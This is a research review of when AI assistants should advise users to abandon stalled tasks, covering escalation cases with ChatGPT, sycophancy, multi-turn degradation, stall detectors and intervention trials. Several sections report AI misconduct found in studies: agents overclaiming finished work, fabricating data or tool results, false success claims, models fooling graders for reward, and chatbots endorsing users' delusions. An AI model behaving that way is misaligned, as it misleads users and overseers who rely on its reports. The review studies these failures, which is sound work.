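This looks like the best example of escalation in this group, because a judge's ruling is very clear feedback. Nippon blames the woman's anger instead, but it had a legal reason to do so. One of its claims is abuse of process, which in Illinois requires an ulterior motive, and a woman who sincerely believed bad legal advice would fit that claim poorly. Nippon also claims that ChatGPT induced her to break the settlement. Anger and ChatGPT's influence could both have played a part, but we can't tell from the complaint how much each contributed.

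Under the stopping rule, it may also have been reasonable for her to continue. Suppose that winning back the benefits would be worth $100,000 to her, and that filing an AI-drafted motion takes an evening she values at $50. A 1 in 2,000 chance of success would then justify filing it. (Her actual chances may have been zero, and courts can penalize people for frivolous filings.) A lawyer's fee would normally discourage such long shots. An assistant can make each attempt cheap enough that it is reasonable for the user to keep going, while other people bear most of the cost. Nippon puts its own costs at about $300,000.

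OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to end Nippon Life's suit, arguing that the people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

### Warnings from other people

Brooks and Dela Torre each told ChatGPT about someone who thought they should stop. When Brooks mentioned his brother's alarm, ChatGPT offered to write a simplified version of the story for him. It allegedly reinterpreted the advice of Dela Torre's lawyer as manipulation. Milton also describes Joe Alary, a man in his 50s from the Toronto area who spent five months and more than $25,000 on a supposed breakthrough with his chatbot. His therapist called the police because he sounded manic, and he ended up in a psychiatric ward, but he refused mood stabilizers after the chatbot endorsed his doubts about them.

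This is a problem for referrals to professionals, because the user can bring the professional's answer back and ask the assistant to assess it. The assistant's reply could matter as much as the referral.

Alary stopped when programmers he had hired opened his work and found only meaningless pseudo-code in a file he had been saving over day after day. Another user, whom Michigan Public (2026) calls James, was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the New York Times and recognized his own situation within a few paragraphs. These cases are weak evidence that challenging the project works better than commenting on a person's state of mind, because Dela Torre's lawyer and judge both addressed the substance of her case and she reportedly carried on. Published stories will also contain more successful interventions than failed ones, because people who are still convinced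 are unlikely to tell a reporter they are deluded.

None of these accounts describes an assistant firmly urging the person to stop while the belief was still growing, so we can't tell from them whether that would have worked. Brooks did give ChatGPT many chances to do so. If the complaint's figures are right, he asked whether any of it was real about once every six hours of use.

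## Tests of whether AI models advise continuing or stopping

A user who suspects that progress has stalled can ask the assistant whether to carry on, as Brooks did more than 50 times. The answer is useful only if the assistant can tell when an approach has failed and will admit it. Researchers have tested models on both points, but mostly with investment stories, document searches and puzzles. The results are direct evidence about the models, but they apply only by analogy to a conversation about fixing a dishwasher that still won't drain.

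### Staw's task with a model as the adviser

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini on versions of Staw's investment task in 6,500 trials. In the first study, the model took the participant's place and divided the final $20 million. It gave a division that had done badly after the first investment an average of $4.65 million if the model had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. It gave a division that had done well more than $14 million in either case. So o4-mini invested according to results, and responsibility for a bad choice made it slightly less willing to continue, whereas Staw found that responsibility made people more willing.

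In the second study, which is closer to what an assistant does, the model acted as a consultant to a vice president who had made the first investment alone. The vice president asked about a plan for the next $20 million, which was either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other one. Each combination of plan and results had 500 trials.

| Results so far | Vice president's plan | Support from the model |
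|---|---|---|
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |

The model never recommended reinvesting after losses, but it hardly ever recommended reinvesting after good results either, so its advice may reflect a general tendency to reject the plan rather than good judgment. An adviser that always recommends stopping will catch every stalled project, but it will also tell many people to stop when they should continue.

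The other two rows are stranger because, taken at face value, they mean that the model usually approved of leaving a successful division and opposed leaving a failing one. The paper sometimes describes the figure as support for the vice president's plan and sometimes as support for escalation. If the figure measures whether the model favored the original division, the two "switch" rows make sense, but the 5.6% still doesn't. The study is therefore weak evidence that o4-mini advises stopping when it should. The consultant also had no part in the first decision, whereas an assistant in a stalled chat has usually suggested the fixes that failed.

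In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages after a failed investment. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was in charge and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. The numbers behind this result are inconsistent, because the paper gives the consumer division's average share as 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% overall. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%.

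In the last study, Barkett and colleagues asked o4-mini to play a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. The character had stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to favor the division, so o4-mini may just have played the part well. The researchers didn't test what advice a model gives a user under that kind of pressure, which would be more useful to know.

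### Dead ends and newer models

Those trials used the April 2025 version of o4-mini. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested nine newer models on a task that looks more like a stalled repair. Each model had to answer a question by searching a small collection of invented documents. Its record of the session already contained ten searches along a trail that led nowhere. In a control version, the record contained ten searches of about the same length that found only irrelevant documents. The model then had 12 more steps to find the useful trail.

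Eight of the nine models were less likely to change direction after the dead end than after the control. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, changed direction in 87% of trials after the control and 23.5% after the dead end. The drop was 15 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for six others, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These seven models still changed direction in more than 80% of trials.

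Describing the failed searches as the model's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference, which is evidence against self-justification as the explanation. Sunk cost doesn't fit well either, because the failed searches used none of the 12 steps. The dead-end record contained names to look up next, and the models may just have looked them up. This would be closer to a mistaken belief than to escalation, but either way a user would get another suggestion in the same wrong direction.

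Other tests give conflicting results on whether models show a sunk-cost effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found none in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whether or not the prompt named the bias. But *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing with failing projects once the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

Models can also stop too soon. *Agon* (2026) reports that its automated research system drops an idea after one failed experiment, where a human researcher would suspect a bug. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that a model called Centaur switched goals more often than the task required. Given these mixed results, advice about stopping probably depends more on the model and the wording than on any general bias toward continuing.

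### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

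The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant over eight rounds of chat. Those who got a sycophantic assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the assistant more and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the imagined disputes, neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor telling people that a human had written it changed how right they felt.

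The study compared the flattering assistant with one that disapproved, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The study also involved quarrels rather than repairs, and it didn't measure whether participants kept trying something that didn't work.

Still, sycophancy could encourage a stalled user to continue. Someone who writes "I think we're nearly there" needs a forecast, but a sycophantic assistant will simply agree. The user may then treat the reply as independent confirmation, even though it contains no new information. A user who writes "this is hopeless" would likewise be encouraged to quit, even with one sensible thing left to try. Sycophancy should therefore reinforce whichever way the user is leaning. It probably favors persistence overall only because people who are still asking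 for fixes tend to lean toward continuing.

Flattery about the project is more one-sided. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, in one case comparing an idea to "multibillion-dollar IP." A project described that way is hard to abandon. The study closest to an ordinary stalled task is *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), in which novices debugged machine-learning code with a chatbot. A highly sycophantic version led them to rely on it too much and do worse, mostly without noticing.

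Newer models differ a lot in how they handle a user's wrong theory. In another part of their study, Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to the question and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points for both versions of GPT-5.6, whose searches turned up much less of the evidence against the guess. It didn't measurably fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The search tool may have caused the drop, rather than sycophancy, because it matched words, so a query that repeated the guess would bring up documents that mentioned it. Either way, an owner who is convinced that the pump has failed could get very different help from different assistants.

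### Why long conversations go wrong

An assistant may give worse advice late in a conversation, when a stalled user most needs good advice. In a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, 15 models did much worse when users revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once. Their performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, according to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026). The models tended to answer before they had all the details and then rely on those early answers, even when the answers were wrong.

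Some newer models still have this problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in systems that look up documents before answering, though at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance over multiple turns. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on follow-ups. Some of that drop may be because the follow-up questions were harder.

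Models may also become less likely to say they don't know. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models medical questions and presented the possible answers one after another. Models that had first abstained often accepted a later suggestion, and they were about as likely to accept a wrong one as a right one. A user who keeps asking an assistant for one more idea may similarly lead it to stop abstaining.

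Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that a model's earlier replies often confused it, and that deleting them restored some of the lost performance on math problems. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models understand. Both explanations suggest that a stalled user should open a new chat and describe the whole problem in one message.

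This affects when to stop. Suppose the dishwasher owner has failed twice, and the cluttered conversation has cut the chance that an attempt succeeds, if the approach is workable, from 40% to 30%. The third attempt is then worth about $12.60 instead of $16.83, which is less than the $15 it costs. It might still be worth making in a new chat, but the owner needs to mention the two failures there, because the assistant would otherwise treat the approach as untried.

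### Not noticing, not saying so and answering anyway

An assistant that offers a ninth fix for a fault it can't solve may not have detected that the approach was failing, or it may have detected this and left it out of the reply. Or its training may have rewarded giving some answer over none.

AI models often fail to notice that a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful attempt had used. They told nine models to judge first whether each task was possible, and to stop if it wasn't. The best model, GPT-5.5, still went ahead in 23.5% of cases, and the worst did so in 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%, so pairing models can help, although it seemed to make things worse in the investment task.

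In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the agents, some built on older models, recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in just one of 1,440 attempts. An agent's report that a task was impossible was therefore almost certainly right, but the absence of such a report was little evidence that the task could be done.

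Models have also been directly observed noticing a problem and not mentioning it, although the evidence concerns broken instructions and unfinished work rather than stalls. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that wrote a report after each answer. OpenAI rewarded the report only for honesty, and it often disclosed shortcuts that the main answer had hidden. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke instructions without confessing only 4.4% of the time. Nearly all of those misses came from real confusion, such as failing to recognize a mistake.

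Ordinary agents are less open about gaps in their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar overselling in everyday use, mostly on larger and harder tasks. When *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave research agents an empty data file, every model made up data and wrote a full report. The models probably noticed that the data was missing, since they had to replace it.

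Some apparent concealment, though, comes from not noticing the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents invented a result, or an excuse for not having one, in 10% to 25% of cases when a tool failed silently. When they received a message that the tool had failed, they reported it honestly. The chance of an outside check may matter too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, in customer-service tasks, false claims of success made up 44% to 52% of failures where only the agent could act, but 3% where a simulated user could check the result. A user who writes "that failed, and so did the last three" may therefore get a more honest answer than one who only asks what to try next.

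The best evidence about rewards comes from *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open models on puzzles that involve reaching a target number using a handful of others. Without prompting, the models almost never admitted defeat, even on puzzles they usually got wrong. Guan and colleagues point to the usual scoring in training, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an admission of defeat. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering scores *p* on average and giving up scores 0, so answering is the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right.

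The researchers changed the scores to 1 for a right answer, 0 for giving up and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores 2*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the chance of being right, so it beats giving up only when *p* is above 50%. They also turned failed attempts into training examples of giving up. Together, these changes cut the rate of futile answers from 65.5% to 7.0% in one small model and from 78.6% to 1.0% in another. OpenAI's alignment blog gives a related example of how rewards can go wrong. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, fooling the grader earns more reward on average.

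These results show that rewards can change the habit in small models. They don't prove that rewards are why commercial assistants keep offering fixes after many have failed, and none of the tests included a person who repeatedly came back to report another failure.

A 50% threshold would also be wrong for many users. The dishwasher owner's first attempt is well worth making even with a 24% chance of success, but a model that gave up below 50% would send the owner to a technician before they had tried anything. To match the owner's break-even point of 12.5% ($15 divided by $120), the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be a seventh of the reward for a right one. The penalty should be much larger for advice that could lock up a car's electronics.

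## Methods for detecting that a conversation has stalled

If an assistant often fails to detect that its approach isn't working, a separate program could monitor the conversation. Researchers have built such programs for customer-service chats, coding agents and tutoring software, but not for conversations with someone repairing a dishwasher. The customer-service results come closest to that case. The coding and tutoring results apply only by analogy, because the software in those settings can usually check directly whether a step worked.

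### Signals in the conversation

Repeated errors are the easiest signal to spot, because a program can compare the latest symptom or error message with earlier ones. An owner who reports for the third time that the dishwasher won't drain clearly hasn't fixed it, but may still be making progress. If three parts are equally likely to be at fault and the owner checks them one at a time, each failed attempt rules out a part and improves the odds for the next.

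Near-identical requests are harder to catch, because people rarely repeat themselves word for word. Ojewale and colleagues collected students' ChatGPT transcripts and the students' own verdicts on them, and found 45 failed conversations. In 10 of these, the student kept prompting without getting anything usable. One sign was increasingly specific requests, so a detector would have to compare what people were asking for as well as their wording.

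Restated constraints were a sign of the most common kind of failure (15 of 45 failures), in which ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student had asked, and the student had to repeat the requirements or steer it back. This suggests a misunderstanding more than a hopeless task, so the user may need advice to start again with everything in one message rather than to stop.

Frustration is a less reliable sign of a stalled conversation than it seems. Students rated their failed conversations 3.02 out of 5 on average, which suggests mild disappointment rather than anger. A detector triggered only by anger would miss many of these conversations, while one triggered by every complaint would repeatedly interrupt developers whose coding agents were doing well.

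To detect a lack of progress toward a goal, a program first has to identify the goal. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, had agents write a plan, keep one step marked as in progress and tick off each step when it was done. A detector could flag any step that stayed open too long. But the agents tick off their own steps, and agents often report work as finished when it isn't. A second AI model could instead read the first one's reasoning. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, used a model this way to label 16 kinds of reasoning failure in AI diagnoses of cloud-software faults.

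The user's own report, when there is one, is a better signal than any analysis of wording. A message like "Still not draining" establishes that the last fix didn't work. But many people close the window without saying whether a fix worked.

### Stopping an agent that repeats itself

Fan and colleagues also used a very simple detector that counts consecutive actions in which an agent uses the same tool with exactly the same input. After five in a row, the agent gets a one-time reminder. If the actions have been failing, the reminder includes the line "Repeating it will NOT work" and an instruction to read the error and try something else. If they have only been returning the same result, the reminder includes an instruction to move on. After eight identical failures, the program ends the run.

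This rule should cause few false alarms, because rerunning the same command seldom helps unless something external has changed, such as a website coming back online. Eight attempts would be far too many for the dishwasher owner, who should stop after three, but an agent's attempts are usually quick and use few resources.

Changing a single character restarts the count, so an agent could try 20 slight variations on a hopeless command without triggering either response. A chat version would miss almost every stall, since "disconnect the battery" and "disconnect the battery for ten minutes" would count as different suggestions.

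It isn't clear how much the rule helped even the agents, because Fan and colleagues were studying other parts of the software and left it switched on in all 176 of their experimental settings.

### Students who practise without learning

Education researchers have worked for more than a decade on a similar problem, which they call wheel-spinning. Under the original definition, which Wan and Beck use in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, a student is wheel-spinning on a skill after ten chances to practise it without mastering it. Mastery usually means three right answers in a row. Using this definition, earlier researchers had found wheel-spinning in 31% of cases in one tutoring system and 38% in another, where a case is one student practising one skill.

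Wan and Beck's detector used signs such as the number of right answers so far, response times and requests for the hint that gives the answer. It rated a case of wheel-spinning as higher risk than a case without it about 88% of the time. Students with the weakest grasp of a topic's prerequisite skills got stuck in 50% of cases, compared with 10% for those with the strongest. But adding a student's results on two randomly chosen skills improved the detector about as much as adding their results on the prerequisites, so weaker students may simply get stuck more often on everything.

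A detector that ranks students well may still be poor at deciding when to interrupt one. Matsuda, Chandrasekaran and Stamper (2016), in *How quickly can wheel spinning be detected?*, built a detector that caught 79% of the cases human reviewers had identified, but only 25% of its warnings were correct. Some of the other warnings went to students who did fail to learn the skill but whom the reviewers hadn't classed as wheel-spinning, so some of those warnings would still have been useful.

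Detection improves quickly once there is some history to analyse. *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared six detectors. In a student's first three steps, almost all of them were right less than 20% of the time and caught less than 20% of cases. By the fourth step, 77.2% of the warnings from one of the two most accurate detectors were right, and it caught 63.5% of cases. From then on, a detector that used only the percentage of right answers did nearly as well as the complicated ones. The detector in *Early Detection of Wheel-Spinning in Cognitive Tutors*, which also used only answers, caught about 75% of cases by the fifth chance to practise.

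The figures depend heavily on what counts as wheel-spinning. Zhang and colleagues also tried a definition based on the software's estimate of the student's chance of getting the next step right. A student is wheel-spinning once another right or wrong answer would hardly change that estimate, but it is still too low for mastery. Detectors did better with this definition, and the same fourth-step detector was right in 90.8% of its warnings and caught 81.4% of cases. But the two definitions agreed on only 14% to 42% of the cases that at least one of them counted as wheel-spinning, depending on the dataset. *Ineffective Learning Behaviors and Their Psychological Mechanisms among Adolescents in Online Learning*, a review, lists other definitions, including more than five attempts without mastery and at least four errors in a row.

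The forecast definition seems more useful for an AI assistant. Ten attempts is an arbitrary cutoff, whereas once the forecast has stopped changing, the user would learn almost nothing from another attempt.

Some students succeed even after ten problems. Kai, Heffernan and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders*, looked at 8,948 cases in which a student attempted at least ten problems of the same kind. In 23% of them, the student got three in a row right on or after the tenth problem and then passed a later test. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers had to drop students who mastered a skill but never took the later test, while keeping those who never mastered it.

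Telling these students apart from the ones who were stuck was difficult. Given one case of each kind, Kai and colleagues' detector would rank them correctly about 68% of the time, or 64% on students it hadn't seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the distinction that matters for a stalled user. It is fairly easy to see that someone is struggling, but much harder to tell whether they will succeed if they continue.

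Most of these detectors also get reliable feedback that an assistant lacks. Tutoring software stores the right answer to every problem, so it can check the student's work at each step. An assistant has to infer from the conversation whether its advice worked, for example whether the dishwasher drained.

### Learning from how past conversations ended

Companies often record whether a chat ended well, but seldom where it went wrong. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, trained a failure detector on those final outcomes alone. The usual approach labels every stage of the conversation with the final outcome, so in a failed booking the greeting gets the same label as the moment when the wrong date was entered. This can still produce useful predictions, but it doesn't help the detector find the turns that matter.

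Three AI judges read failed conversations in full and rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant to the failure. The first of these turns usually came more than halfway through the conversation.

The new detector therefore learns two numbers for each turn, its apparent risk and how much weight to give it. A conversation's overall score is the weighted average of the risks, and training adjusts both numbers until the scores match the known outcomes as closely as possible. Greetings appear in both good and bad conversations, so they should end up with little influence. In a live conversation, the later turns don't exist yet, so the detector estimates the weights from the turns so far. It then combines the most worrying turns with a prediction made in the usual way.

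A second program decides whether to raise an alert or wait for another turn. Its training aims for the highest value of

α × accuracy − (1 − α) × delay

where α is a setting above 0 and no higher than 1. With α at 0.9, the program tends to wait for better evidence. With α at 0.1, it alerts early and is wrong more often. An operator can change the setting without training the program again.

| Conversations | First highly relevant turn, on average | Best accuracy of new method | Best accuracy of large AI model |
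|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 73% of the way through | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Appointment booking | 84% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Asking for charity donations | 59% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Agents using apps | 63% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| Agents in a text-based world | 69% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The last column shows the results when Baidya and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025, to estimate the chance of failure after each turn. In customer support, its best accuracy matched that of the new method. The new method did better in all five settings once the researchers accounted for how early each prediction came, and it was far cheaper. Each check of a support chat cost less than a thousandth of a cent and took 0.03 seconds, compared with two cents and 3.6 seconds for GPT-5.2. Today's models are much stronger and would probably judge better, but the price difference would still matter to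 a company with millions of chats.

On a combined measure of accuracy and earliness, the new alert program beat the best earlier methods for timing alerts by 3% to 42%. However, a simple cut-off, which raises an alert as soon as the predicted chance of failure passes a fixed level, also beat those methods in all five settings. The new program improved on the cut-off by only 1% to 14%. A good estimate of the chance of failure and a sensible cut-off may therefore provide most of the benefit.

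The accuracy figures also make the detectors look better than they are. They don't account for how late an alert came, and a detector can score well just because most conversations succeed. On Ojewale and colleagues' 194 student conversations, a detector that never gave a warning would have been 77% accurate.

Late evidence limits how much any detector can help. In a support chat of 20 turns, the first highly relevant turn would come at about turn 15, so a detector that waited for it could save the customer only the last few turns. Earlier detection may be possible, because judges who have read the whole conversation might pick out the failure itself rather than the first hint of it.

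### Handing a customer over to a person

The support chats in this study most closely match a stalled user's situation. They failed because of incomplete troubleshooting, delays, misunderstandings and customers giving up. Baidya and colleagues suggest that an alert could prompt a handover to a human, but note that a busy support team may care more about avoiding costly false alarms than catching every failure early.

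The study measured whether the alerts were right and how soon they came, not whether a handover helped. A handover wouldn't always help, because some of these chats failed when somebody escalated the problem and then nobody followed it up. Handing a customer to an overloaded team may only move the stall to that team.

Companies would also have trouble getting outcome data to train a detector for a general assistant. A support desk eventually marks each case as resolved or unresolved, but someone asking a general assistant about a dishwasher may leave without a word either because it now drains or because they have given up. If a company counted every sudden exit as a failure, it would train its detector to warn people who were about to succeed. Training may not require many conversations, since 813 were enough for the detector used on the donation chats.

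### Warning after every follow-up

Without any training, an assistant could treat every follow-up prompt as a sign of trouble. In Ojewale and colleagues' 194 conversations, this would have flagged the 61.5% (about 119) that had at least one follow-up. These failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for the other 75.

| | Failed | Didn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one follow-up (warning) | 36 | 83 | 119 |
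| Single prompt (no warning) | 9 | 66 | 75 |
| Total | 45 | 149 | 194 |

The rule would catch 36 of the 45 failures, or 80%, but 83 of its 119 warnings would be false alarms. Matsuda and colleagues' neural network performed roughly as well, although the tasks are too different for a proper comparison. The rule would also bother some people more than others, because 80% of the coding conversations had follow-ups, compared with 31% of the brainstorming conversations.

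The 36 would also include cases where a factual error or a bland answer, rather than a stall, let the student down. A warning about lack of progress would have made little sense to those students.

### When a warning is worth giving

Whether 83 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the conversation has stalled. A correct warning brings the user a benefit *B*, and a false alarm costs *C*. The average value of giving the warning is then

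*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is above zero when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a false alarm does as much harm as a correct warning does good, the assistant should warn when a stall is more likely than not. Baidya and colleagues' accuracy measure builds in this assumption by weighting false alarms and missed stalls equally. α controls how long to wait, so changing it doesn't alter this weighting.

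The dishwasher is a low-stakes case. Suppose the owner will make one more attempt unless the assistant advises against it. If the approach can't work, a warning saves $15 of effort. If it can, the warning deprives the owner of a 40% chance of saving $120, which is worth $33 on average after subtracting the $15 of effort. The assistant should therefore warn the owner when the chance that the approach can't work exceeds 33 / (33 + 15), or 69%. After two failures, that chance is 65%, so the assistant should say nothing. After three, it is 76%, and the assistant should warn the owner. The original stopping rule gives the same stopping point because both calculations weigh the same costs and benefits.

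In a high-stakes case, a tenant might be using an assistant to fight an eviction with a court deadline next week. Suppose an unnecessary visit to a lawyer would cost $200, while a correct warning would be worth $10,000 to the tenant. The threshold is 200 / 10,200, or about 2%, so the assistant should recommend a lawyer even if it is fairly confident that its own help is working.

With a threshold that low, a stall detector hardly matters. The students' single-prompt conversations failed 12% of the time, so if legal conversations fail at a similar rate, the assistant should refer every tenant at the start. But a warning given to everybody risks becoming a general disclaimer, which people may well ignore. *B* has to include that risk, so it may be much smaller than $10,000.

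By the same formula, the follow-up rule would be worth using only when *B* is between about 2.3 and 7.3 times *C*, because only then does knowing that someone has sent a follow-up change the decision. Below that range, a 30% failure rate doesn't justify a warning. Above it, even a 12% failure rate does, so the assistant should warn everybody.

### What the transcript leaves out

Many results are never reported in the conversation. An assistant that helps someone repair a dishwasher can't see whether it now drains. Kai and colleagues point out that a student who suddenly masters a skill may have had help from a teacher or a classmate, which the software doesn't record. Similarly, an assistant's logs don't record the help of a neighbor who comes round with a multimeter.

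Users also have purposes that they don't mention. A student in Ojewale and colleagues' study complained that a piece of writing "still sounded very AI," a fault that a draft can have even when it follows every instruction. Someone who seems stuck can also be enjoying the repair or want to learn how the machine works. In 11 of the 45 failures, the researchers couldn't identify a cause even with both the transcript and the student's own notes.

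The obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask "Did that fix it?" after each suggestion. The answers would show whether its suggestions worked and, over time, would also provide the data needed to train a better detector. Users could decide how much to reveal. Asking wouldn't help users who wrongly believe that everything is going well, as Brooks did in his first two weeks.

Closer monitoring could detect some stalls that other methods miss, but it would reduce users' privacy. *System for Detecting Learner Stuck in Programming Learning* describes software that combined students' heart rates with changes in their code and alerted the teacher when someone seemed stuck. People in the small test class thought the alerts were appropriate, but few people would wear a heart monitor to get help repairing a dishwasher.

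Ojewale and colleagues, by contrast, let students delete conversations after submitting them and told them to leave out anything sensitive or private. Those are good protections, but they probably remove many conversations about illness, money and legal trouble, where a missed stall could do the most harm. A detector trained only on what people are comfortable sharing would have the least data on those cases.

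## Trials of messages that interrupt, withhold advice or suggest stopping

A stall detector is useful only if its warning changes what people do. No published trial appears to have tested an assistant that recommends stopping after its own help has repeatedly failed. ChatGPT now encourages breaks during long sessions, but there seem to be no public evaluations of that feature or of similar reminders in other chatbots. The available evidence comes from a few experiments with AI assistants in other situations and a larger literature on warnings to gamblers, and it applies to stalled users only by analogy.

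An assistant could interrupt in several ways, some much more direct than others.

| Type of message | What the dishwasher owner might read | Tested with an AI assistant? | Did the test measure stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing progress | "Three fixes tried, still not draining" | Yes, in a writing task | No |
| Asking the user to reconsider | "Would you start this repair today?" | Yes, in imagined decisions | Only as a choice on paper |
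| Proposing another method | "Test the pump before buying one" | Yes, in imagined decisions | Only as a choice on paper |
| Advising a stop | "I'd call a technician now" | Apparently not | Yes, among gamblers |
| Refusing to continue | "I won't suggest another fix" | Yes, on single questions | Only among gamblers |

### Showing progress

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a chat window that lists the user's goals and marks each one after every reply as confirmed, contradicted or ignored. Twenty people had 15 minutes to produce an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as formal language for one and a conversational style for the other. Ten used this window, and the other ten used one that listed the goals without marking them.

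People who could see their progress found the task less mentally demanding (an average of 2.7, compared with 3.9) and put less effort into reviewing the conversation. Some used the explanations to change how they wrote their prompts, while people with the plain window often repeated their first one. But both groups sent about three to five messages, and the software counted a similar number of goals met in each group (3.7 and 3.8).

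The people with the progress display nevertheless felt that the replies met their goals more often. This is slightly worrying, because a display that makes the work feel easier and more successful without improving it might keep people going when their progress has stalled. They also rated the accuracy of the software's progress marks at only 2.9 out of 5. Progress on a repair should be easier to score than progress on an article, since people can check whether the dishwasher drains. Because the time was fixed at 15 minutes, the trial couldn't test whether the display makes people quit sooner.

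### Asking people to reconsider, or telling them what is better

In the most relevant large trial, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that applies psychology to policy, gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US online scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no AI. A second could chat with an assistant built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. A third had to message the assistant before answering. A fourth also had to message it first, but it was instructed to ask reflective questions instead of giving answers.

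In the sunk-cost scenario, participants imagined organizing a club's annual meeting. They had booked a hotel room for it, and then the local library offered a better room for free. Half were told they had already paid a nonrefundable $300 for the hotel. The rest were told they had paid a nonrefundable $30 and would owe another $270 on the day of the meeting. The shares below come from adding the coefficients in BIT's regression, so they are approximate.

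| AI help | Chose the hotel after paying $30 | Chose the hotel after paying $300 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 52% | 29 |
| Optional chat | 24% | 47% | 23 |
| Required chat, with advice | 16% | 32% | 16 |
| Required chat, with reflective questions | 29% | 53% | 24 |

Only the group that had to read advice showed a significantly smaller gap than the group without AI. The assistant had told them that the library was the better choice regardless of what they had already spent. Even so, about a third of those who had paid $300 stayed with the hotel.

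With the reflective questions, the gap between people who had paid $300 and those who had paid $30 narrowed slightly, but only because more of the $30 group chose the hotel. The questions didn't make the $300 group less likely to choose it. Asking people to think again doesn't tell them what they got wrong, and it may help them find reasons for what they already wanted to do. This fits the earlier finding, from research without AI, that listing pros and cons wasn't among the methods that reduced escalation.

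The scenario isn't a clean test of sunk costs, though, because switching would save $270 for somebody who had paid $30 but nothing for somebody who had paid $300. A person with a small reason to prefer the hotel, such as having already told the members where to go, could sensibly switch in the first case and stay in the second.

Dropout is a bigger problem. About 6% of people without AI dropped out, compared with 30% of those who had to read advice and 35% of those who got reflective questions. This was probably because waiting for the assistant made the survey longer. BIT calculated that several of its results could shrink substantially or even reverse under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out.

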